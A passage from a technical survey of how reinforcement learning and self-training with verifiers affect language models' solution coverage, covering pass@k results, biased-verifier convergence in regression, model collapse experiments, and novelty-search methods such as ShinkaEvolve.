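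Supervised fine-tuning retained more coverage than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths dataset with each method. Within 256 attempts, the supervised model matched or beat the base model's coverage on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the DAPO model solved 40.8% with one attempt and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Supervised tuning trains the model to copy written solutions, so it can teach methods the model would hardly ever have tried, whereas DAPO can reinforce only the model's own attempts. The comparison shows that the base model could have learned to cover more than it did with DAPO, but not that supervised tuning would do as well on text the model wrote itself.

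### Does longer training expand what a model can solve?

ProRL's developers disagree with the pessimistic reading. According to Wu and colleagues, they think coverage stalls mainly in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that long enough reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. ProRL penalises the model for moving away from the base model, but periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent version of the trained one, so the model can keep moving. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*.

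The counts support part of this view. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside maths, but it also lost 113 questions outside maths. Longer training made things worse in a run of DAPO, a plainer recipe, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 after 30 steps to 5 after 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that such totals conceal real learning. Pass@*k* for a problem with success rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a small increase in *p* raises pass@*k* by about *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) times that increase. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%, but raising it from 12.5% to 25% has no visible effect because pass@256 is already almost 100%. When a group of 8 attempts contains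 even one success, the problem is probably in this higher range. Most updates in standard training therefore can't improve pass@256, but they keep concentrating the model's probability on a few solutions.

In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training can work without a correct example because wrong attempts received a reward of −1, which shifts probability away from the model's usual mistakes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning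 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports pass@256 above the base model's when the training problems are chosen to be ones the model can nearly solve.

So a fall in coverage isn't evidence that a model has learned nothing new, and the fall isn't inevitable.

We can learn little about the largest models from these experiments. The question-by-question counts stop at 14 billion parameters, where the losses were much smaller than at 1.5 billion, partly because the stronger base models left fewer questions to gain. At 32 billion, Wu and colleagues measured only how varied the final answers were. After DAPO training, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%, and the entropy of 32 answers to the same question, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Some of that drop comes from the model being right more often, so it doesn't show that coverage fell.

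### Rewarding rare answers and pass@k

He and colleagues changed the reward to favour unlikely proofs. If a group has *G* proofs, ranked from 0 for the most probable upwards, a correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (*G* − rank) / *G*

and a wrong one still earns nothing. The most probable proof in a group of 32 earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable earns 0.99. Because the bonus applies only to proofs that Lean accepts, it never rewards novel errors. In one pass through the training problems, the base model solved 7,707 of 9,600, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version with the new reward 8,065. That version also used a stronger penalty and two rounds of updates per batch. The cost was a slight loss with one or two attempts per theorem, and the extra updates took longer.

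A proof may be improbable only because its variable names are odd. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) therefore sorts a group of attempts by high-level strategy, then gives more weight to correct attempts whose strategy is rare in that group. The result depends on how well the method recognises when two attempts use the same idea. DivPO, which Fithian and colleagues describe, applies a similar preference to tasks without an exact checker. It trains the model to prefer rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones, so a judge that underrates novel answers would undermine it.

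Developers can also reward pass@*k* directly, by rewarding a group of *k* attempts if at least one is correct. The formula for the value of a small improvement shows that, with *k* = 8, an improvement on a problem the model solves 1% of the time counts about 7.5 times as much as it would under the ordinary reward, while an improvement on a problem it solves half the time counts only 0.06 times as much. Training therefore does little to make fairly good performance reliable, which makes the model less useful to people who want one answer. This method also can't reward a solution that appears in none of the attempts.

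In Liu's model, training can limit such trade-offs by guaranteeing that no problem's success rate falls below a chosen fraction of its original level. Under the strict assumption that every method is indispensable for some problem, a guarantee of 100% rules out any gain in pass@1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers some practical support for protecting existing successes. Most of the advantage of its corrective method came from preserving success on problems that the base model could already solve with repeated attempts, although the tests covered only one model family and two maths benchmarks.

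### Protecting low-probability tokens

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study individual tokens instead of whole answers in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They found that GRPO gradually eliminated unlikely uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an attempt fails, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including these. Adding a general bonus for randomness made performance collapse sooner because it also promoted irrelevant words.

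Their method, Lp-Reg, works in three steps:

1. At each position, it discards tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability as presumed noise.
2. It scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1.
3. If a token from a failed attempt has an unusually low probability but survived the first step, training adds a penalty for departing from the scaled-up distribution. This penalty grows sharply as a surviving token's probability approaches zero.

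This penalty reverses the order of the two distributions in the usual penalty for leaving the base model, so it grows when a token's probability nears zero. With Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg reached an average accuracy of 60.2% on five maths tests, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Training a 32-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 3,000 steps and took 81,204 GPU-hours.

Those results measure accuracy, so they don't show how many rare solutions survived. Lp-Reg's first step is also a typicality filter, since it protects moderately unusual reasoning but treats the most unusual as noise. If the top token has a probability of 80%, Lp-Reg leaves every token below 1.6% unprotected, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found good continuations much further down the list.

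### Training on deliberately different attempts

Unlike the methods above, which reinforce or protect answers the model already samples, DRY-SFT changes which answers the model samples. In this method, Fithian and colleagues fine-tune the model on deliberately different programs without filtering them. DRY-SFT raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points across three sets of coding problems. The tuned models solved 244 of the 600 problems that the base model had failed in all 200 attempts, and failed 37 that the base model had solved.

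Pass@1 fell on all three sets, but the tuned models overtook the base model with two or three attempts. Tuning therefore helps when a test suite can pick out the working program, but hurts a user who wants a single answer. The gain also depends on the starting model. Among nine models, the six with the least varied programs gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points, but some of the other three lost coverage.

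They also trained on half of the problems in each set and tested on the other half, with and without an exact filter on the training programs. On DS-1000, the filter kept only 689 of 2,500 programs but raised pass@100 from 69.6% to 72.8% and pass@1 from 32.0% to 33.6%. On the other two sets, it raised pass@1 by one or two points and made no clear difference to pass@100. Once the model had produced varied candidates, removing the wrong ones did not measurably reduce coverage.

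## What repeated rounds of filtering converge to

A small bias in a filter acts again in every round of a self-training loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where such a loop ends up in linear regression, a setting simple enough for proofs.

### A filter centred on the verifier's beliefs

In their model, each output *y* depends on an input *x* through *y* = *x*·θ* + noise, where θ* is the true list of coefficients and the noise has standard deviation σ. The loop starts with an estimate of θ* from real data. In each round, the current estimate generates new values of *y*, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate comes only from the accepted pairs. The verifier accepts a pair if

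|*y* − *x*·θc| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σc

Here θc is the verifier's estimate of the coefficients, *r* is the maximum distance it allows between θc and the true coefficients, ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and σc is an allowance for noise. The left side is the distance between the output and the verifier's prediction, so this is a typicality filter that uses the verifier's knowledge as its reference. Yi and colleagues call the distance between θc and θ* the verifier's *bias*. *Selectivity* refers to *r*, and a smaller *r* makes the filter stricter.

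Although the verifier only accepts or rejects samples and doesn't output θc, Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to θc if the number of accepted samples grows every round. After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance from θc is at most ρ^(2*k*) times its starting value, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the rounds include more samples. The factor ρ is below 1 and is smaller for a stricter filter, so stricter filtering speeds up convergence without changing the limit.

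### Passing the truth on the way

Suppose there is only one number to learn. The truth is 2.0, the verifier's centre is 1.5 and the first estimate is 2.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and *r* and σc are both 1, so the verifier accepts values between −0.5 and 3.5. With unlimited samples, each new estimate is the average of the accepted part of a bell curve centred on the old one:

new = old − [φ(3.5 − old) − φ(−0.5 − old)] / [Φ(3.5 − old) − Φ(−0.5 − old)]

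where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Distance from the verifier's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The biased verifier appears to work very well for two rounds. The error shrinks almost to zero as the estimate passes 2.0, then grows until it exceeds the initial error.

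False rejections drive the later decline. When the estimate is exactly right, the generated values have the same distribution as real data, yet the verifier rejects 6.7% of them for being too high and only 0.6% for being too low. The accepted values average 1.88, so the next round would move the estimate away from the true value.

The estimate passes the truth in the first round with *r* = 0.5, but takes 15 rounds to do so with *r* = 2. In both cases, it then continues to 1.5. To stop when the estimate is closest to the truth, a developer would need a measure of error that doesn't come from the verifier, such as a test on real data the verifier hasn't screened.

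The filter in this example has both an upper and a lower limit. Yi and colleagues also proved that with only one limit, the estimate never converges. If the verifier accepted everything below 3.5, the estimate would fall without bound. A perplexity cutoff with a maximum and no minimum is similarly one-sided, though the proof covers only bell-shaped data with a fixed spread.

### Why the first round often helps

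An estimate from a small amount of real data has high variance, meaning it would change a lot with another sample. Filtering pulls the estimates from different samples closer together, which reduces the variance, but it also pulls them towards θc, which adds bias. The first round improves the model if the lower variance reduces error by more than the added bias increases it.

In the one-number example with a better verifier, centred on 1.9, the formula that Yi and colleagues derived gives an expected squared error after one round of about

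0.0005 + 0.60 / *n*

where *n* is the number of real examples behind the first estimate and the supply of accepted samples is unlimited. Without the verifier, the error is 1/*n*. With 100 real examples, a round of filtering lowers the error from 0.0100 to 0.0065. With 2,000, it raises the error from 0.0005 to 0.0008. The verifier is the same in both cases, but the larger dataset already contains more information than the verifier can add.

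Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, self-training doesn't converge in one round, because the accepted outputs still reflect the estimate that generated them.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues then tested the theory on an image generator trained on only 500 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in the main experiment it was trained on all 60,000 real training images. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic for each digit and retrained the generator on those.

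Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated severely. The filtered loop therefore recovered much of the benefit of the full dataset, but information from that dataset had already entered the loop through the verifier. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented the collapse but no longer improved on the first model.

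The researchers attribute the plateau to the first 500 images, which limited the generator's variety, and to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that were harder to generate. Selecting a fixed share for each digit kept all ten digits in the data, but it couldn't ensure that an unusual way of writing a 7 would remain.

A second measure, a likelihood-based loss on real test images, came closer to the predicted reversal. In a 50-round version of the experiment, the loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened to about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). The outcome was about the same whether the researchers added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round. FID, which measures how realistic the digits looked, kept improving during the same late rounds.

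The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. After initial training on an eighth of the data, the model summarised the training articles. The researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, retrained the model on them and repeated the process for 15 rounds. Test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting score.

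This fits the theory less closely than it may seem. The test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so it couldn't reveal any bias in that score. The model also always chose its most likely next token, so it produced only one summary per article. The filter therefore selected articles that the model already summarised well, and never chose between a conventional and an unusual summary of the same article.

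### Why other theories reach other conclusions

Feng and colleagues had already shown that an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse, and in their theory it can do so completely. They studied a single round of training on two-way labels. If the generator mislabels a share *p* of the examples, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones, the new model becomes perfectly accurate with unlimited data whenever

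*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong when *p* is above that value. The condition amounts to correct labels outnumbering wrong ones after filtering. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can therefore cope with a generator that is wrong almost 75% of the time.

The result is more optimistic than Yi and colleagues' because a two-way classifier only has to assign each example to the correct class, and the remaining errors cancel out as long as they are the minority. In numerical estimation, however, any systematic bias in the accepted values shifts the average.

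The condition is also a poor test of whether a filter preserves novelty, because it uses one average rate for all correct labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, the typicality filter kept 720 of 730 correct solutions and 180 of 270 wrong ones. By the formula, this filter could tolerate an error rate of about 60%. The actual rate was 27%, so the filter meets the condition even though it rejected every novel-correct solution.

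In practice, the verifier also has to suit the generator. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries. Training on summaries selected by the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than training on those selected by Llama-2 itself.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, return to linear regression but centre the verifier on the truth, so that it accepts answers within a threshold δ of the correct value. When δ is small enough compared with the spread *s* of the generated answers, and enough samples pass the filter, each round multiplies the remaining squared error by at most 2(δ/*s*)⁴/9, apart from a small sampling error. The pull towards the verifier's centre works much as it does in Yi and colleagues' model, but it leads to the truth here because the verifier is centred there.

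Their analysis also requires the answers to vary, which matters for novelty. If a model's answers vary less than its typical error, a strict verifier mostly keeps questions that the model already answered well, and the next model learns little. This resembles the problem with one summary per article. Stricter filtering can also leave too few examples or too narrow a range of them. Sheen and Zhou tested this with 11 thresholds on a model that predicts how similar people will judge two sentences to be. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest error, although noise in the human ratings may have contributed.

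A third kind of filter removes text that it classifies as synthetic. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses loops in which each round's data combines new real data with output from the previous model. Suppose 10% of the data is real, and a classifier wrongly discards 20% of the real data and lets through 40% of the synthetic data. The share of real data rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. As the model improves, its outputs become harder to tell from real data. If they become indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, and discarding data at random leaves the real share at 10%.

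This filter doesn't pull the model towards a fixed wrong answer, but it also doesn't test correctness. It only separates real data from synthetic data, so it can't distinguish a correct synthetic proof from a wrong one. If a round contains no new real data, the classifier has none to find.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved a general limit. If the new data depend on the truth only through the old data, then any estimate based on the new data can be matched or beaten in average accuracy by one based on the old data. The proof assumes that the process generating the new data is known and that the measure of error is convex, as squared error is. The limit still holds when the original real data are reused.

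The other two regression studies are consistent with this limit, even though their loops improve without any new real data. Their verifiers accept or reject outputs using information about the truth that the generator lacks, so the new data carry outside information. If the verifier had access only to the generator's information, the limit would apply.

### Repeated pretraining on OLMo-2

The theory covers small statistical models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran a self-training loop on OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose pretraining data is public. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text, then continued pretraining on it. The researchers varied how many tokens of real text the model received as a prompt for each passage.

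| Model | Average task score before | After three rounds | Perplexity on real text before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 | 11.0 | 11.8 to 12.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 | 9.6 | 10.1 to 10.2 |

The decline was slow but occurred with every prompt length. In a control experiment, the researchers trained on a billion tokens of real text instead. The smaller model's average score rose, and the larger model's stayed at 65.3, whereas it fell to 64.5 after a round of training on its own text. The training settings therefore don't explain the losses.

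None of the runs in the table used a filter. Nakamura and colleagues tested one round of filtering on the smaller model. They generated three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 for the original model. Perplexity on real text rose in all three cases, slightly more than it did without filtering. None of the three filters improved the model, but the experiment doesn't show what many rounds of filtering would do.

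The theory would predict this failure to improve, because the current model calculated the perplexities and so the filter added no information that the model lacked. In the one-number example, this is like centring the accepted range on the current estimate in every round. The filter then cuts equally from both sides, so the average moves only through sampling errors, which accumulate from round to round. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-improvement depends on people building outside knowledge into the pipeline.

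### Does the filter set a ceiling?

In the LessWrong discussion of bootstrapping, harsimony used examples from Go to defend the claim that the filter's quality limits improvement. A learner that plays only against random moves soon wins every game and then learns nothing more from the results. An untrained learner that plays only against a superhuman opponent loses every game, so it also learns nothing.

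Gwern disputed the ceiling and replied that this depends on what the learner takes from each game. A method that uses only the final result stalls in both cases. But a learner that works out the rules by watching random moves can then practise against itself until it is superhuman. A learner that copies the superhuman opponent gets about 80 excellent example moves from every game it loses.

The ceiling argument therefore applies best to loops in which acceptance or rejection is the only outside information. Yi and colleagues analyse such a loop, and its outcome can be worse than a ceiling. In the worked example, the model comes very close to the truth and then moves away from it, even though the filter separates outputs as sharply as before. A sharper filter with the same centre makes this happen sooner.

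Even with an exact checker, the generator can limit progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports two rounds of training on exactly verified outputs. Pass@8 rose in both rounds, but the gains shrank on the easier of two problem sets, apparently because the model was running out of new problems it could solve. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that generates its own training environments. However reliable the check is, progress stops when the accepted environments no longer become more varied or require new kinds of calculation.

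### Training on one's own conclusions

A model that trains on its own conclusions may also reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it reasons about a question at length, then trains only on its final answer. Sometimes this teaches the next model to give a carefully reasoned answer without repeating the reasoning, but when the answer is wrong, the next model starts from it with more confidence and makes further mistakes.

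Self-training can entrench a wrong answer when each round selects for the answers the model already favors. A model trained on unlimited, unselected samples of its own text wouldn't change, because the samples already match its probabilities. But suppose it gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds. Majority voting has the same effect.

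*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by treating the generator and the verifier as two noisy signals. Self-correction tends to fail when both have the same noise, because the check repeats the mistake it should catch. The expected gain is positive if updates are small enough, the generator's signal isn't pure noise, and the verifier is reliable enough. The paper suggests getting that reliability from outside structure, a group of verifiers or an exact source of answers.

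The lock-in argument is strong for a closed loop but much weaker for a model that runs experiments, executes code or consults people before it reaches a conclusion, because such a model encounters evidence against some of its mistakes before training.

### If the verifier improves

Replacing the verifier changes the value the loop converges to. If a developer replaced the verifier with one centred on 1.9 after round 5 of the worked example, the estimate would stop falling at 1.72 and rise towards 1.9, leaving a final error of 0.1 instead of 0.5. But developers have to train the new verifier on information from outside the loop. If they retrained it on the outputs it had accepted, its centre would move towards the model's estimate, and the two could converge on a value unrelated to the truth.

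*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that replaces its verifier during the loop when a candidate does better on a separate set of comparisons and meets further conditions. It also gives a formula for the resulting gain. If the verifier picks one of two responses, and exactly one is adequate in a share *q* of pairs, the share of adequate picks rises by *q* times the improvement in the verifier's accuracy on those pairs. For example, if *q* is 40% and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gain is 8 percentage points. If the generator never produces a good unusual answer alongside a bad one, *q* is zero for such answers, and a better verifier does not increase how often they are picked.

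A verifier can also help by teaching the generator. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a trained verifier gave written feedback on each attempt, the generator revised its answer, and training rewarded final answers that matched known correct ones. The verifier's errors therefore didn't affect which answers counted as correct. The generator's first attempts also improved, even without the verifier.

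### If new information enters each round

Fresh data can counteract a biased verifier, but how well they do so depends on whether they pass through the same filter. The table extends the worked example, with the verifier still centred on 1.5, to show where the estimate settles if real data make up a fixed share of every training set.

| Share of real data | Real data bypass the filter | Real data pass through the filter |
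|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Training only on real data still gives the wrong answer if the verifier screens the data first, because it rejects more high values than low ones. A developer would have the same problem after adding new experimental results to a self-training loop and discarding those that a judge rates as implausible.

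Without a biased verifier, fresh data can drive the error to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved this for a simple model of next-token prediction, provided that every round contains at least a fixed share of new real data and the rounds keep getting larger. If the rounds stay the same size, later models never do better than the first, on average. With 1,000 examples per round, of which 10% are real, the squared error settles at about five times its initial level.

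They also trained a small GPT-2-style model on film plots. It collapsed when each new round used only text it had generated. It didn't collapse when each round included plots it hadn't seen, and in one of the two versions they tried, it kept improving.

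## Open-ended systems that reject the familiar instead

A filter can also discard outputs because they resemble earlier ones. Researchers who study *open-ended* systems, which should keep producing new things without a fixed goal, have built such filters since 2008. These filters keep unusual outputs, but they need another way to exclude the strange errors that a typicality filter would remove.

### Novelty search

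The standard example is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) set out in *Abandoning Objectives*. It modifies evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, choose some as parents and make altered copies of them. Such an algorithm normally chooses parents by their progress towards a goal. Novelty search instead chooses candidates that behave unlike earlier ones. The score of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

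novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they appeared. The distance is between behaviours, so two different neural networks that steer a robot to the same spot count as identical.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They compared it with direct search, which used the same algorithm but rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, and *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes how the robot in the harder maze has to move completely away from the goal before it can reach it. Suppose 20 robots have stopped in a dead end 10 units from the goal, about 1 unit apart, and another has stopped in an empty corridor 60 units from the goal. Direct search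 would choose parents from the robots in the dead end. Under novelty search, those robots would score about 1, while the one in the corridor might score 55 and become a parent.

Novelty search reached the maze goal in significantly fewer evaluations than direct search. In a second task, it produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reran novelty search on the same two mazes. With the best settings, novelty search solved them in 49 and 48 of 50 runs. On two harder mazes, it succeeded in 39 and 24 runs, even with more than three times as many generations.

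The algorithm still checked whether each robot had reached the goal, so that it could stop when one did. It used novelty to choose which candidates to build on and an exact check to identify solutions. In self-training, a single filter often does both jobs. Mistakes are also more harmful there, because a wrong proof in the training set trains the next model on an error, whereas a useless robot in the archive only wastes some computing time.

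### Distance also rewards noise

Novelty search works in a maze partly because a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. Lehman and Stanley argue that physics and the robot's body limit the possible behaviours in many practical tasks. Text has no such limit. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ in about 500 places, and after 10,000 such strings, a new one still differs from its 15 nearest neighbours in about 450 places on average. A novelty score would therefore reward random strings almost indefinitely, while a working program with one improved line would score close to zero. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

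In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, a rule that kept only the 100 distant ones would keep all 10 novel correct solutions but also 90 errors, and accuracy would fall from 73% to 10%. A reversed typicality filter therefore still discards correct outputs, but familiar ones instead of novel ones.

*Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that a person has to choose how novelty search measures behaviour, so the diversity it achieves also depends on that person's beliefs. If the measure compares the wording of proofs, a proof with renamed variables counts as new, but if it compares only the final results, a new proof of an old theorem counts as a duplicate.

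### Keeping out the junk

The simplest addition is a *minimal criterion*, a test that every candidate must pass before it can reproduce, however novel it is. For programs, the criterion might be that the code runs without crashing. A 2010 extension of novelty search used this idea and solved two mazes more consistently than plain novelty search or direct search. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, dropped the novelty score and evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together, with a criterion for each. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful agents.

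A minimal criterion protects only against the errors it tests for. If it only checks that a program runs, the program can still return the wrong answer. A stricter criterion removes more errors, but it may also remove half-working programs that could have led to something better. If the criterion is a judge's opinion of whether an idea is plausible, the system is again filtering for typicality.

A *quality-diversity archive* sorts candidates by kind and keeps the best of each. If the textbook method for a task scores 95 and an unusual one scores 60, a filter that keeps only the best overall drops the unusual method. The archive keeps both, because each competes only with its own kind. It can also keep bad early attempts that later prove useful. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of POET, which evolves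 simulated terrains alongside agents that learn to cross them. POET periodically moves agents between terrains, and the agents eventually master some terrains that direct training can't solve. But an invented method that gives wrong answers can also fill an empty place in an archive, unless the quality score reveals the errors.

*Learning progress* instead rewards an experience for how much it improves a model's predictions. A model that predicts coin tosses is wrong half the time before and after watching a thousand of them, so it makes no progress. It also makes none on facts it already knows. The reward is highest for material that the model doesn't yet understand but can learn. AdA, an agent that Hughes and colleagues discuss, trained on a related principle. Out of 25 billion possible tasks, its training system prioritized those from which the agent could learn most. But new abilities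 became rarer after about a month, because the tasks and the agent's network were both too limited.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues combine novelty and learning in a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a series of artefacts, such as images, proofs or game strategies. An observer studies the first *t* of them and predicts a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

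- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later artefact *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

E is the average over any randomness in the artefacts. Under the first condition, an observer who stops learning will always face a later artefact that is harder to predict. Under the second, seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

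The table compares an observer's error on random static with its error on a series of proofs that introduces a new technique. The error is the number of bits needed to describe each artefact, given what the observer has seen. Each image of static has 1,000 pixels, which are black or white with equal probability. The technique first appears in proof 11 and recurs in every later proof, and proof 20 adds a second new idea. The figures for the proofs are invented.

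| Artefacts already seen | Any later image of static | Proof 13 | Proof 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,200 |

The errors for the proofs decrease down each column, as learnability requires, and increase from proof 13 to proof 20, as novelty requires. An open-ended system would have to continue both patterns. The static fails both conditions once the observer knows that each pixel is a coin toss, although a distance score would count every image as new. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise. It may keep surprising the observer, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

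By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn. It may still seem open-ended to a person for a long time, since nobody can remember all of its training data.

### Falsehoods are learnable too

Suppose that the technique in proof 11 contains a hidden division by zero, and that every later proof repeats the mistake. The first of these proofs is surprising and the next ones less so, as in the table. The error ℓ compares an artefact with the observer's prediction, and neither condition depends on whether the artefact is correct, so even a long fantasy series can be novel and learnable. The novelty condition would eventually exclude a single repeated trick, but not a body of errors that keeps growing more elaborate.

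Learnability therefore helps against random errors but not against the systematic ones that are common in self-training.

An observer's learning can be better evidence of correctness when it involves predicting something the system can't make up. Hughes and colleagues treat successive versions of AlphaGo as artefacts. Human players improved their results against AlphaGo by studying its moves, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so a version with false beliefs about the game would tend to lose. Similarly, a false scientific theory is harder to sustain if the observer has to predict experimental results as well as the theorist's next paper.

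A system that meets the conditions of novelty and learnability can still have blind spots. Hughes and colleagues cite strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. They conclude that the two conditions give "no guarantee of coverage".

The learnability condition can also cause false rejections. A correct proof that an observer can't follow is no more useful to that observer than noise. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player, for whom AlphaZero at some point stops being learnable because its style is too unusual to copy. A self-training loop that used a weak model as its observer could discard the most advanced correct outputs along with the noise.

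Hughes and colleagues call an observer inside the loop a *proxy observer*, and suggest that language models could fill this role because they have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. Such a proxy would presumably share many language-model judges' preference for familiar text. Hughes and colleagues argue that an open-ended system has to refine its knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence", and they don't present their definition as a test of truth.

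### ShinkaEvolve

Some current systems reject familiar outputs but leave correctness to a separate check. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe one in *ShinkaEvolve*. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system then tests the new version for novelty:

1. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The system compares these numbers with those of earlier programs in the same subpopulation.
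3. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.
4. The system runs the programs that pass, and an evaluator scores the results.

The language model therefore receives every program above the cutoff, including close copies. This gives useful small edits another chance to be accepted, since changing one constant can fix a program while barely changing its embedding.

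One task was to fit 26 circles into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve beat the previous best solution, from the AlphaEvolve system, with about 150 evaluations, whereas comparable systems typically need thousands. In a comparison on this task, rejecting programs above the similarity cutoff gave much better results than accepting everything. Adding the language model's judgment improved results only marginally further. It is hard to judge a small edit's worth from its text, and running the edited program may take little more compute than judging it.

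ShinkaEvolve also favours programs with few offspring when it chooses parents. It multiplies a program's performance score by 1/(1 + the number of offspring), so a program with four offspring gets a fifth of the weight it had with none. Always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled. The offspring weighting can't reward nonsense for long, because an unusual program that performs badly gets a low performance score.

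A strict duplicate filter doesn't ensure that a system moves far from its starting point. On a set of programming contests, ShinkaEvolve improved existing solutions by about 2.3% on average, but its changes mostly stayed close to the originals. The filter can ignore correctness only because the evaluator checks it, and Lange and colleagues limit their method to problems with a well-defined numerical objective.

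### SPARQ

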